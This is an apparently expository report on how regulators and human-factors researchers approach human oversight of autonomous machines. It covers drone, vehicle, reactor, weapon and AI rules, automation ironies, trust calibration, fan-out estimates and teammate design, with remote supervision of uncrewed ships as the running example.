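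Level 2 has two parts, cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the AI helps a person reach that person's goal, and the designers fix in advance who does what. In collaboration, the person and the AI pursue a shared goal and can redistribute tasks as they go. Collaboration is more flexible, but its oversight is harder to assess before approval because the operator's workload depends on how the two divide the work during operation.

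EASA is now turning part of this guidance into formal specifications. In Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, it proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to the terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the work builds on the second issue of the guidance, which covers Levels 1 and 2. Machines with a distant supervisor or none, the arrangement most like an autonomous ship, belong to Level 3, where EASA is still exploring what to require.

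In a 2026 paper for a conference of civil aviation directors, EASA warns that operators may trust AI too much or too little. This describes the problem better than Article 14, which mentions only over-reliance. An operator can cause a collision by overriding a correct manoeuvre as well as by accepting a wrong one.

Existing duties still apply at every AI level, so the pilot in command of a crewed aircraft remains responsible for the flight. The levels do not set a general response time or a number of aircraft per person. An applicant would have to work these out for the particular system.

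### American drones beyond the pilot's sight

Under the existing US regulation, 14 CFR 107.35, nobody may pilot more than one ordinary commercial drone at a time without a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *A New Air Traffic Control*, by Audronis and Abramovitz, explains this limit before presenting software meant to let one person control many drones. The pilot, or a network of observers, must also keep the drone in sight throughout the flight. Flights beyond visual line of sight need an individual waiver too, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*.

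The proposed Part 108 rules would make such flights routine and replace the numerical limit with a judgement. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 (FAA, 2025). Congress had given the agency 16 months from then to issue a final rule, so the deadline is 7 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the White House office that reviews regulations received the final version on 10 July and had not cleared it by 3 December.

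The proposal divides the overseer's job between two roles, according to FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. An *operations supervisor* is responsible for overall safety and security, including staff training. *Flight coordinators* directly oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary to keep conditions safe. Neither role would require a pilot's certificate. Sarah Nilsson, an aviation lawyer, points out that this moves responsibility from an individual pilot to a company. IMO instead kept one named master for every ship.

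According to *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), proposed section 108.210(b) would forbid a company to assign a coordinator more drones than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. The FAA would judge proposals to fly several drones case by case. Some permits also limit the size of a company's whole fleet, but this does not determine how many drones one person oversees.

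The words "and emergency" make this a demanding standard. A coordinator may cope easily with 20 drones on a calm day, when one of them needs attention now and then, but a sudden storm or a network failure can affect all 20 at once. A company that has to plan for that case must either keep the number of drones low or ensure that each one can land safely without help. The fact sheet suggests the second solution, since operators would need procedures for losing communication with a drone. But the strictness of the standard depends on what evidence the FAA accepts, which could be a company's own estimate of what a coordinator can "safely manage".

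The FAA proposes not to require pilot certificates because the drones will largely fly themselves. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the proposal's preamble, in which the agency argues that certification is "not consistent with the envisioned UAS [unmanned aircraft system] and operation". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that drone operators objected, warning that coordinators would issue high-level commands through automated systems, which would effectively rule out traditional piloting. Porathe recommends the same kind of command for ships, but a coordinator who never learned to fly has no piloting skills to fall back on if the software that interprets the commands fails.

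Another part of the proposal shows that sensors can limit a coordinator as much as skill can. Drones would automatically detect and avoid "other cooperating aircraft", which in practice means aircraft that broadcast their position. Outside airports and certain other areas, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast would have to give way to the drone. Its pilot would have to spot the small drone in time, while the coordinator might not see the aircraft on the screen and so have no reason to intervene. The FAA reopened comments on these provisions in January 2026. According to Ryan, a later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

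### British vehicles with nobody in charge

British law distinguishes self-driving vehicles that need a person on board who can take over from those that do not. The person who can take over is called the *user-in-charge*. They need not watch the road while the vehicle drives itself, and they are immune from prosecution for most offences arising from how it drives. The vehicle can issue a *transition demand* (a handover, as this reference uses the term), and the immunity ends if the person has not taken over by the end of the transition period.

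Under UN Regulation 157, an international standard for automated lane-keeping systems, a car that asks its driver to take over and gets no response must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins a manoeuvre to minimise the risk, such as slowing to a stop in its lane. A fixed time like this is easy to test and enforce. It works because the situation is much narrower than a ship's voyage. The driver is in the seat, the car keeps driving in the meantime, and it can carry out the manoeuvre itself if nobody responds.

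When nobody on board needs to be able to take over, section 12 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government license *no-user-in-charge operators* and impose requirements on them for each journey. A licensed organisation is therefore responsible, as it would be under the American drone proposal. The section leaves later regulations to set out what the operator's staff must be able to do, how quickly, and for how many vehicles.

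Those regulations are still in preparation. The government's call for evidence, the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, has chapters on operator licensing and transition demands. A separate consultation on ten draft safety principles closed on 9 September 2026. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* explains that the principles should ensure that vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard applies to how the vehicle drives and does not specify which skills a person in a control room needs or how competent they must be.

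Commercial services can start before the licensing scheme exists. The Department for Transport brought forward the part of the Act on permits for automated passenger services, including trials without a safety driver, partly to learn what problems arise when the vehicles are in use. That part took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). The first pilot permits will last about 12 to 18 months, and later ones up to five years, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services* (2026). Short permits let the government correct its rules before many companies depend on them, provided it collects data on the remote staff as well as the vehicles.

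### Reactors that do not count on their operators

Rules for conventional US nuclear plants set how many people each reactor needs. Under 10 CFR 50.54, a licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is operating, and a plant with a single operating unit needs at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now offers another route through Part 53, an optional framework for licensing new reactors that took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Part 53 creates a category called the *self-reliant-mitigation facility*. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* explains that the designers of such a plant must show that it meets the safety criteria without relying on human action to limit the consequences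 of an accident. A plant that qualifies can use "generally licensed" operators, whom the NRC does not license individually. The framework also contemplates smaller crews and remote operation, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*.

Part 53 reverses the reasoning in the transport rules. IMO's Code allows a ship to depend on its operator, then requires that the operator be able to cope. Under Part 53, a developer must first prove that the plant can do without operators in an accident to qualify for lighter operator rules. The time budget no longer matters for those accidents, because the safety case does not depend on anyone meeting it. The plant still has trained operators, and the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), an industry group, complains that the new category does not appreciably reduce training records.

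This approach only partly works for ships. A reactor can be designed to shut down and cool itself by natural processes, but a ship in traffic has no equivalent, since stopping may put it in another vessel's way. The principle can still apply to single functions. If an uncrewed ship can safely hold position for several hours in a given area, its approval for that area need not depend on an operator responding within minutes.

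### Human judgement over the use of force

The EU AI Act does not cover military systems. In the US, the main policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued on 25 January 2023. Its best-known clause requires that commanders and operators of weapons with autonomous functions be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, so it would not cover a navy's autonomous cargo ship.

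The clause does not require a human to approve every attack, though people often read it that way. The Pentagon recognises three categories of weapon, which Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* relates to the usual "loop" terms. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, so the human is roughly in the loop. An operator-supervised weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can stop it, so the human is on the loop. A fully autonomous weapon needs no further human action after someone activates it, so the commander exercises judgement beforehand by deciding where, when and against what to use it.

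Everyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon is responsible for acting with appropriate care and following the law of war, according to the Department of Defense's summary. The directive also calls for controls that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. For operator-supervised weapons, the operator has to be able to end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. The directive doesn't set this limit in seconds but, like the time budget, ties it to the harm.

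Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the central clause as ambiguous as it had been in the 2012 version. The word "appropriate" could justify either careful approval of each target or a single decision to launch. The argument for the wording is that no single level suits both a missile-defence gun, which may have seconds to respond, and a planned strike. But that is a reason to set different requirements for different weapons, and the directive mostly leaves those requirements to the officials who review each weapon.

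The policy may soon change. In July 2026, Just Security argued for updating the definitions without replacing them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a first step towards legislation. The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

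### The four answers side by side

| Rules and status in late 2026 | Who is responsible | What they must be able to do | How quickly | For how many machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (applies from December 2027 or August 2028) | Provider and deployer | Understand, monitor, interpret, override and stop the system | No figure | No figure |
| European aviation AI (guidance, with specifications proposed) | Pilot in command, on a crewed aircraft | Oversee automatic decisions at Level 2 | No general figure | No general figure |
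| US drones, Part 108 (proposed) | Company, through its operations supervisor | Intervene to keep flights safe | No general figure | As many as one coordinator can safely manage, even in an emergency |
| British vehicles without a user-in-charge (licensing in preparation) | Licensed operator | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Left to regulations |
| US self-reliant reactors, Part 53 (in force, optional) | Plant licensee and its operators | Run the plant; the safety case does not count on them in an accident | No response time counted on in an accident | Depends on the plant's staffing plan |
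| US weapons, Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon | Exercise "appropriate" judgement | Before unacceptable damage, if operator-supervised | No figure |

The narrower rules set firm numbers: one drone per pilot, ten seconds for a driver in the seat, four licensed people for one reactor. In each case the regulator could assume a particular machine and a person in a known place. As regulators extend their rules to more kinds of machine and to remote supervisors, they replace numbers with words such as "safely" and "appropriate". This is reasonable as long as someone later has to supply the missing number and justify it.

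### Can a requirement for oversight do harm?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks such rules can do more harm than good. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies from around the world on public bodies' use of algorithms. Some prohibit decisions made without a human, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and others require human involvement to be meaningful.

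He first points to research suggesting that people are bad at the tasks these policies give them. They defer to poor advice, override good advice, and struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong. He then argues that the policies can make a flawed system look legitimate without making it safer. If the public believes that a competent person is checking the system, an agency can adopt it when it would otherwise have been unacceptable. When the system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

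Green's cases come from government, for example risk scores that judges see before deciding whether to detain someone. Failures of oversight are easier to detect in transport. A judge may never find out that a score was misleading, whereas a remote operator who misses a collision course will usually find out within minutes, and a simulator can reproduce the situation. There is therefore less excuse for approving an arrangement that nobody has tested. The second step of Green's argument applies to transport with little change. A flag state could certify a ship partly because it has a master ashore, even if that master is subject to the capability gap that da Luz describes.

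The best reply is that a rule can require proof that the oversight works. Green himself proposes something close to this. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to show that it is appropriate for the decision, support any proposed form of human oversight with evidence, and submit both to public review.

In 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved a plan by NuScale, a US developer of small reactors, for three licensed operators to run up to 12 reactor modules from one control room. The conventional staffing rules did not cover this arrangement, so NuScale had to justify it, and tested crews in a simulator under heavy workload. The reactors were designed to need very little from operators in an accident, which helped NuScale's case. A shipping company that wanted one person to supervise six ships could face a similar test, in which ordinary operators sit through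 a long quiet period and then have to handle two ships in trouble at once.

This kind of proof has limits because volunteers in a simulator expect something to go wrong, while an operator in the third uneventful month may not. Tests also measure skills when they are fresh, and a software update can change the task after approval. A regulator would have to repeat the tests, compare the results with service records, and be willing to refuse approval when operators fail. A test that every applicant passes would give the system the same false legitimacy that Green objects to.

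## What theory predicts about people who supervise machines

A regulator who wants proof that oversight works first has to know how it is likely to fail. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have had detailed ideas about this for more than 40 years. Most come from industrial plants and cockpits, but they apply to a remote operations centre with few changes.

### The ironies of automation

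In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) asked what happens to the operator of an industrial plant when engineers automate as much of the plant as they can. One irony she described is that engineers often automate because they think operators are unreliable, but then depend on those same operators for the most difficult work.

Engineers can only automate the tasks they know how to specify, so the operator gets whatever is left. Those duties may be an arbitrary collection that nobody designed as a job. On an autonomous ship, for example, software holds the course across an empty sea while the operator handles unusual situations, such as meeting a freighter whose steering has failed.

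The operator then has to check that the automation is working and take over when it isn't. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. But people usually take over because something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

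Knowledge also fades, since people recall best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. If the first operators in a remote ship operation centre are former ship's officers, the centre's early safety record may likewise be better than their successors could achieve.

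Operators also need to understand what is happening now, which takes time. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act immediately after an alarm can't do this, so they make their first decisions with very little information.

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Monitoring therefore has to rely on alarms, and somebody has to notice if the alarms fail. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, an autopilot that applies more and more rudder to hold a course may keep the ship on track until the rudder reaches its limit.

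Her last objection is that if engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the person cannot check its reasoning in real time. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" and thought operators could only judge whether a decision looked acceptable. IMO's Code calls for operators to verify decisions, but they can probably do so only in this limited sense. For example, an operator can see that a planned turn leads towards shallow water, but cannot recalculate every alternative that the software rejected.

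Bainbridge's account predicts that remote ship operators will handle ships worse the longer they go without practice, will often give poor first orders after an alarm, and will miss gradual changes that don't set off an alarm.

### Losing track of the situation

Mica Endsley, who developed the three-part definition of situational awareness, concentrates on the operator's understanding of events. The *out-of-the-loop problem* occurs when people who monitor a machine lose awareness of what it is doing and so become less able to step in. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) gives three causes: poor displays, lapses of vigilance and complacency, and a loss of mental engagement. Better displays would help with the first, but the operator's attention may still wander.

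Slides published by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, summarise a meta-analysis that distinguishes two effects of greater automation. People look less at the underlying process and can miss a failure altogether. They also understand less of what the automation is doing when it fails, so they intervene incorrectly, too late or not at all. An operator could therefore respond to an alarm within seconds and still give the wrong order.

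Endsley summed up the research in what she calls the *automation conundrum*, which also appears in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to know what they need to and be able to take over. A system has more automation when the automation covers more functions, runs for longer, has a higher level of control or handles longer sequences of tasks. An uncrewed ship on an ocean passage is highly automated in all of these ways.

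People are bad at judging when their awareness is poor, so they often don't know when to compensate for it. Endsley cites her meta-analysis of 37 studies, which found a very weak relationship between people's measured awareness and their own ratings of it. She also cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness and 45% reported becoming more complacent.

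A remote operator who says "I'm ready" before accepting control may therefore be sincere but mistaken. A centre would learn more by asking a factual question, such as which of two nearby ships has to give way. Software updates create a similar problem, because an operator may still expect the ship to behave as it did before the update.

### Trusting too much or too little

Operators also have to decide how far to rely on the software. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, so it can differ from trust. An operator may trust the collision-avoidance software but have no time to switch it on.

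Too much trust leads to *misuse*, where people rely on automation in conditions it cannot handle. Too little leads to *disuse*, where they reject automation that would have done the job. Lee and See describe how well trust fits the machine with three terms:

- *Calibration* is the match between the level of trust and what the automation can actually do.
- *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An operator who trusts a mediocre system almost as much as an excellent one has poor resolution.
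- *Specificity* is how closely trust follows particular functions and moments. An operator with high specificity might trust the software to follow a route but not to detect small boats, and trust it less in fog.

Trust also reinforces itself. People who trust a system use it, see it work and come to trust it more. They may also check it less often and so miss occasional faults. People who distrust it switch it off, so they get little evidence that it has improved. Two operators who start with slightly different attitudes can therefore end up treating the same ship in opposite ways.

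This theory predicts that a remote operator will tend to accept the next manoeuvre without much checking after a hundred uneventful crossings. If the ship makes one strange turn, the same operator may override sound manoeuvres for some time, because trust recovers gradually. Lee and See review experiments in which a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error.

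Other experiments in their review found that a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce people's trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Continuing to trust the others is sensible when a part has broken, but it could be a serious mistake on a fleet of ships running the same software, because a flaw that appears on one ship is probably present on all of them.

### Whether there is enough time

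Skill, awareness and trust all affect how long an intervention takes. The intervention can only work if

*noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + the ship's response ≤ the time budget*

The delay between the operator's order and the ship actually turning or slowing counts against the budget.

In this example, a ship is travelling at 18 knots, or about 9.3 metres a second, towards a disabled vessel stopped in its path. The first sign of trouble comes when the vessel is three nautical miles away. If the ship has to be turning by the time it is one mile away, the time budget is the 400 seconds it takes to cover the two miles in between. All the times in the table are assumptions made for this example.

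| Step | Assumed time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alarm | 30 seconds | 0.15 nautical miles |
| Understanding the situation | 150 seconds | 0.75 nautical miles |
| Deciding what to do | 60 seconds | 0.30 nautical miles |
| Giving the order | 20 seconds | 0.10 nautical miles |
| Ship begins to turn | 60 seconds | 0.30 nautical miles |
| Total | 320 seconds | 1.60 nautical miles |

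The operator succeeds with 80 seconds to spare. If another ship occupies the operator for the first two minutes, the total rises to 440 seconds and the turn begins 40 seconds too late. The turn would also begin too late if the alarm sounded half a mile later, because the operator would have 100 fewer seconds.

Understanding is the longest step in this example and the one the out-of-the-loop problem affects most directly. Faster radio links and better steering controls would save only a few seconds. An operator who took a quarter of an hour, as Bainbridge's plant operators might, would need the first sign four and a half miles before the deadline.

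Bainbridge argued that the way to handle a failure depends on how much time there is to respond. If the process can run for several minutes while someone works out what is wrong, a person can handle the failure. If it fails within seconds, it requires a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, they should not build the system. For cases in between, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they can perform them without thinking. A ship can face all three cases on one voyage, because the time available shrinks as it moves from the open sea into a narrow channel.

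### How many ships one operator can run

Time spent on one ship is not available for the others. The usual way to estimate the limit comes from research on robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, begin with *neglect time*, which is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. They compare this with the effort of dealing with the robot, which usually depends on how long that takes. The number of robots that one person can run, or *fan-out*, is then

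*time each can run alone ÷ time each needs + 1*

If each ship can run alone for 18 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, one operator can in theory handle 18 ÷ 3 + 1 = 7 ships. While the first ship runs alone, the operator has time to deal with six others.

With seven ships, the operator would be busy for the whole of every 21-minute cycle. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Seventy per cent of 21 minutes is 14.7 minutes, which is enough for four ships.

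Cummings and Mitchell also account for the time vehicles spend waiting for the operator. The 3 minutes already include the wait while the operator works on a vehicle's problem. A vehicle may also wait in a queue behind another vehicle, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help, and they add these two waits to the time each vehicle needs. If the added waits total 3 minutes, the estimate falls from seven ships to 18 ÷ (3 + 3) + 1 = 4.

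They applied the formula to a simulation in which each operator supervised four uncrewed aircraft on a mission against air defences. Including the waits reduced the estimated capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators had lost track of what was happening. More automation can shorten the queue, but operators still have to notice exceptions. With a highly automated design that needed operators only for exceptions, the estimate fell by 36%.

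The result depends heavily on inputs that can change for the same ship. Olsen and Goodrich explain that neglect time falls when a robot meets more obstacles, and that users who distrust a robot intervene sooner. Each robot also takes more effort to supervise as the number of robots grows, because the user has to remember what all of them were doing. The result will be lower in a busy strait than in mid-ocean. Waiting time also rises with the number of ships, so a planner cannot measure it with three ships and assume it will be the same with six.

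Researchers disagree on whether the simple formula's estimate is too high or too low. Cummings and Mitchell treat their lower figure as an upper limit rather than an exact prediction. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports that the largest manageable team is always at least as large as the simple estimate. That work used mathematics and simulation to study how the limit depends on variation in the times and on the order in which a person attends to the robots. Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each model includes, since good scheduling raises capacity and lapses of awareness lower it. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) introduced a model that they found more accurate than the common ones based on neglect time. A company could reasonably use such a formula to choose how many ships per operator to test,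 but not as proof that an operator can handle seven.

### Why averages mislead

The simple formula uses average times, yet the dangerous moments are those when several ships need help together. Suppose that each ship needs attention 10% of the time, independently of the others. To find how often at least two need it at once, subtract from 1 the chance that none does and the chance that exactly one does. For six ships, this is

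*1 − 0.9⁶ − 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵ = 1 − 0.5314 − 0.3543 = 0.1143*

| Ships | Average workload | Two or more need attention at once | Time in an eight-hour watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 30% | 2.8% | About 13 minutes |
| Six | 60% | 11.4% | About 55 minutes |

Doubling the number of ships doubles the average workload but quadruples the overlap. With six ships, two or more would need attention at the same time for nearly an hour of each watch. A manager who looked only at workload might still approve the arrangement, because the operator stays below the 70% level. Having to wait may be harmless if the second ship's request is routine, but not for the ship in the 18-knot example, which had only 80 seconds to spare.

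The assumption of independence is also optimistic, because one storm or faulty software update can affect every ship at once. But a centre can reduce some of the overlap by planning, for example by making sure two ships with the same operator don't enter port at the same time.

### Which predictions could turn out wrong

Much of this theory is plausible but hard to refute. The automation conundrum, for example, predicts that operators will take over less well from a very reliable system than from a less reliable one, other things being equal. But it does not predict how much worse they will do, or at what level of reliability the problem becomes serious.

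Even if the conundrum holds, more automation can make a ship safer overall. Suppose that one system fails 100 times a year and its operators catch 90 of the failures, so 10 get through. A better system fails 10 times a year and its less attentive operators catch only 5. The operators now catch half of the failures instead of 90%, but only 5 get through. Endsley mentions a related idea from the psychologist Chris Wickens, the *lumberjack effect*, in which automation improves routine performance but can make the outcome worse when something unusual happens. Whether the automation is worthwhile then depends on how bad those rare outcomes are.

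The evidence that automation erodes people's skills is weaker than the claim's popularity suggests. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) reports that few experiments have tested the claim and that most of the evidence is correlational. In one simulator study, short-haul pilots were better at flying manually than long-haul pilots, who probably make fewer landings. But the two groups flew different aircraft, so practice may not have been the only cause of the difference.

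A much older experiment measured forgetting directly, though without any automation. Participants learned to keep a model aeroplane level and straight, then stopped practising for up to two years. Those who had gone a year or more without practice did worse at first, but recovered in about 15 minutes. That is much less reassuring for an operator who has only 400 seconds than for one who has time to warm up. De Winter and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people forget procedures more readily than continuous control skills. Remote operators who give orders through menus may therefore lose the skills they need most.

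Situational awareness does not always fall either. de Winter and colleagues note several studies in which automated driving improved it, which can happen when drivers have a reason to stay attentive. Endsley answers that automation makes awareness more variable, because it frees people to look around but also lets their minds wander. This is plausible, but a theory that allows awareness to rise or fall needs to specify when each will happen.

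Studies of monitoring identify some of those conditions. According to Lee and See, people missed failures of highly reliable automation when they had other tasks to do, but detected almost all of them when monitoring was their only task. Researchers found the same pattern with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults. Boredom alone therefore does not explain the misses. An operator who supervises one ship and has nothing else to do may notice more than Bainbridge's half-hour limit suggests, but an operator who supervises four is in the situation where people missed failures.

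The most exact of these predictions concerns trust. Lee and See describe an equation in which the effect of a fault is greatest at first and then fades. It accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on automation. But fitting past behaviour is easier than forecasting a new operator's, and the equation does not supply the values for a ship. An experiment could show just as clearly that the fan-out estimates are wrong, because experimenters can add ships until performance drops. Simulator studies can also time how long people need to take over.

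### Can better design remove the ironies?

Some researchers reply that the problem lies in how engineers divide the work. De Winter and colleagues debate this in the case of cars. Abbink blames *traded control*, in which either the driver or the machine steers while the other waits. He prefers *haptic shared control*, in which both act on the steering wheel together and the driver feels which way the machine is steering. A co-author replies that traded control is the more promising way to improve road safety. They agree that traded control works better in simple environments and shared control in moderately complex ones.

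Sharing control could keep an operator involved with one ship in a difficult channel. It probably wouldn't work for several ships at once, because the operator can steer only one by hand at a time. The same limit applies to the intermediate levels of automation that *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored as a way to keep people involved, since operators can run fewer ships when each one requires more involvement.

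The opposite approach is to stop depending on people at short notice. Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, reject arrangements in which a person must spend long periods monitoring a machine that is in control. They argue that the machine will tend to fail suddenly and in complex situations, when the person is least able to help. A planned handover is more realistic, since a car can warn its driver well before it leaves the motorway. They doubt that this is enough for a warship, where battle damage can force a handover at any moment. A cargo ship falls in between, because its arrival at a port is predictable but an engine failure is not.

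Better automation would help in both cases if it could keep the ship safe while the operator caught up. That would remove the time pressure, but the operator would still lose practice. As Frizell and Weir describe the dilemma, a system that can only occasionally act alone saves little work, while one that acts alone most of the time gives its operator little experience.

Job design can recover some of that experience. Porathe suggests scheduling each shift so that an operator alternates between supervising several ships on open-ocean passages and fewer ships in harder waters. Each period would have an *operator readiness level*, which includes the longest time the operator might take to respond. The software would adapt to this figure, for example by requesting help earlier, and would never hand control to an unprepared operator.

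Short spells of manual work may also help. Lee and See describe a flight simulation experiment in which participants took back a monitoring task from the automation for 10 minutes and were then substantially better at detecting its failures. In 1983, Bainbridge had proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. She warned against creating artificial computer failures to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting the system.

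A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore wanted operators to practise general problem-solving strategies as well as set responses. She found it ironic that companies trained people to follow instructions and then relied on them to provide the intelligence the instructions lacked.

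## Whether to treat the machine as a teammate or a tool

Some researchers try to improve oversight through better training and shift patterns for operators. Others ask what the software would have to do for people to work with it as they work with each other, and some of them call such a machine a teammate. Their opponents think the word misleads designers and operators, and that an autonomous ship is a very advanced tool. The dispute affects what engineers build, for example whether they design a ship to question its operator's orders.

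### What people expect of a team player

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) starts with how people coordinate. People who work together enter into what the paper calls a *Basic Compact*, an often unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals and prevent breakdowns in coordination. They must be able to predict and direct each other. They also need *common ground*, the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. Anyone about to drop out has to signal this to the others. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may turn on the emergency blinkers to warn other drivers that the car will be less predictable.

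Common ground takes effort to maintain. During an army exercise that researchers observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had seen it, so he called that person to check. A remote operations centre has the same problem if its screens show an alarm but not whether anyone has noticed it.

The paper sets out ten challenges for software that works with people. It deals with automation in general, so the ship examples in this table are only illustrations.

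| Challenge | What a ship's navigation system might have to do |
|---|---|
| Enter into a Basic Compact | Warn the operator before it stops performing a function |
| Model the other party's intentions and actions | Work out whether the operator is already dealing with a problem |
| Be predictable | Keep to the manoeuvre it has announced, and respond to similar situations in similar ways |
| Be directable | Accept new limits during the voyage, such as a wider berth for fishing boats |
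| Reveal status and intentions | Show the planned track, and the reason for it, before turning |
| Interpret signals | Recognise from a lack of response that the operator may have missed an alarm |
| Negotiate goals | Show that the arrival time conflicts with a safe passing distance, and offer alternatives |
| Plan collaboratively | Let the operator change one leg of a route, then recalculate the rest |
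| Help manage attention | Hold back a routine engine message while the operator is avoiding a collision |
| Keep the cost of coordination down | Avoid asking for confirmations that nobody needs |

Managing attention is especially hard when a machine is in difficulty but has not yet failed. Designers usually set a threshold that triggers an alarm. Klein and colleagues object that a rigid threshold tends to trigger the alarm either too early, which interrupts people too often, or too late. The three-mile alarm in the example watch is rigid in this way because it sounds at the same distance however busy the operator is.

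Software that adapts to the situation could do better, but the paper warns that it can also be less predictable. If a ship learned to give an experienced operator fewer alarms, that operator could no longer be sure that the absence of an alarm meant there was no problem.

According to the paper, no automation that existed or was on the horizon in 2004 could enter fully into the kind of compact that people make, though some might eventually take part as a young child or a novice does, interpreting things literally and anticipating poorly. Software has since become far better at language, and a ship could now discuss its route in ordinary sentences. But to be a good teammate in this sense, it would also have to work out what its particular operator has and hasn't noticed.

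### Designing for interdependence

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already argued that users must be able to see what a machine is doing and redirect it easily. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, added a third requirement and turned the ideas into a design method. Each requirement applies to both the person and the machine:

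- *Observability*: each shows the relevant parts of its status and knowledge, and can interpret the other's signals.
- *Predictability*: each acts predictably enough for the other to rely on it when planning.
- *Directability*: each can influence what the other does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

Designers should provide enough of each, rather than as much as possible, because too much information can be as harmful as too little.

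The method starts by breaking a job into steps and listing what each step requires. Designers then rate how well the person and the machine can each do the step alone, and how each could help the other. Help is essential when one of them cannot do the step, and optional when it just makes the work faster or more reliable, such as a colleague mentioning that it has started to rain.

In the example watch, the operator learned that the freighter's steering had failed, but the software had no record of this and could go on treating the freighter as a ship that would give way. Applying the method would show that the operator needs a way to pass this information to the software. A better design might let the operator mark the freighter as "not under command", the collision rules' term for a ship unable to keep clear, so that the software could recalculate.

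Johnson and colleagues used their method in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a US government contest in which people remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. The signal took at least half a second to get through. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. The robot couldn't recognise the hose, so the operator placed a virtual hose on the screen to show it where the hose was, and dragged the virtual hose back into position when the robot's estimate drifted.

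The team first tried to automate the grasp and lift with a fixed script. The robot could not check its own grip, and the script did not let the operator check it either. After many failures, the engineers let the operator preview each step, and later also change, repeat or skip it. In the contest's five hose runs, 8 of the 50 scripts still failed, and the operator recovered from all eight.

The operator gave 99% of arm commands by moving a virtual arm on the screen. But the team would have failed three of the five runs without the older option of controlling individual joints. This result supports the IMO Code's requirement for a separate way to take control, even if operators rarely use it.

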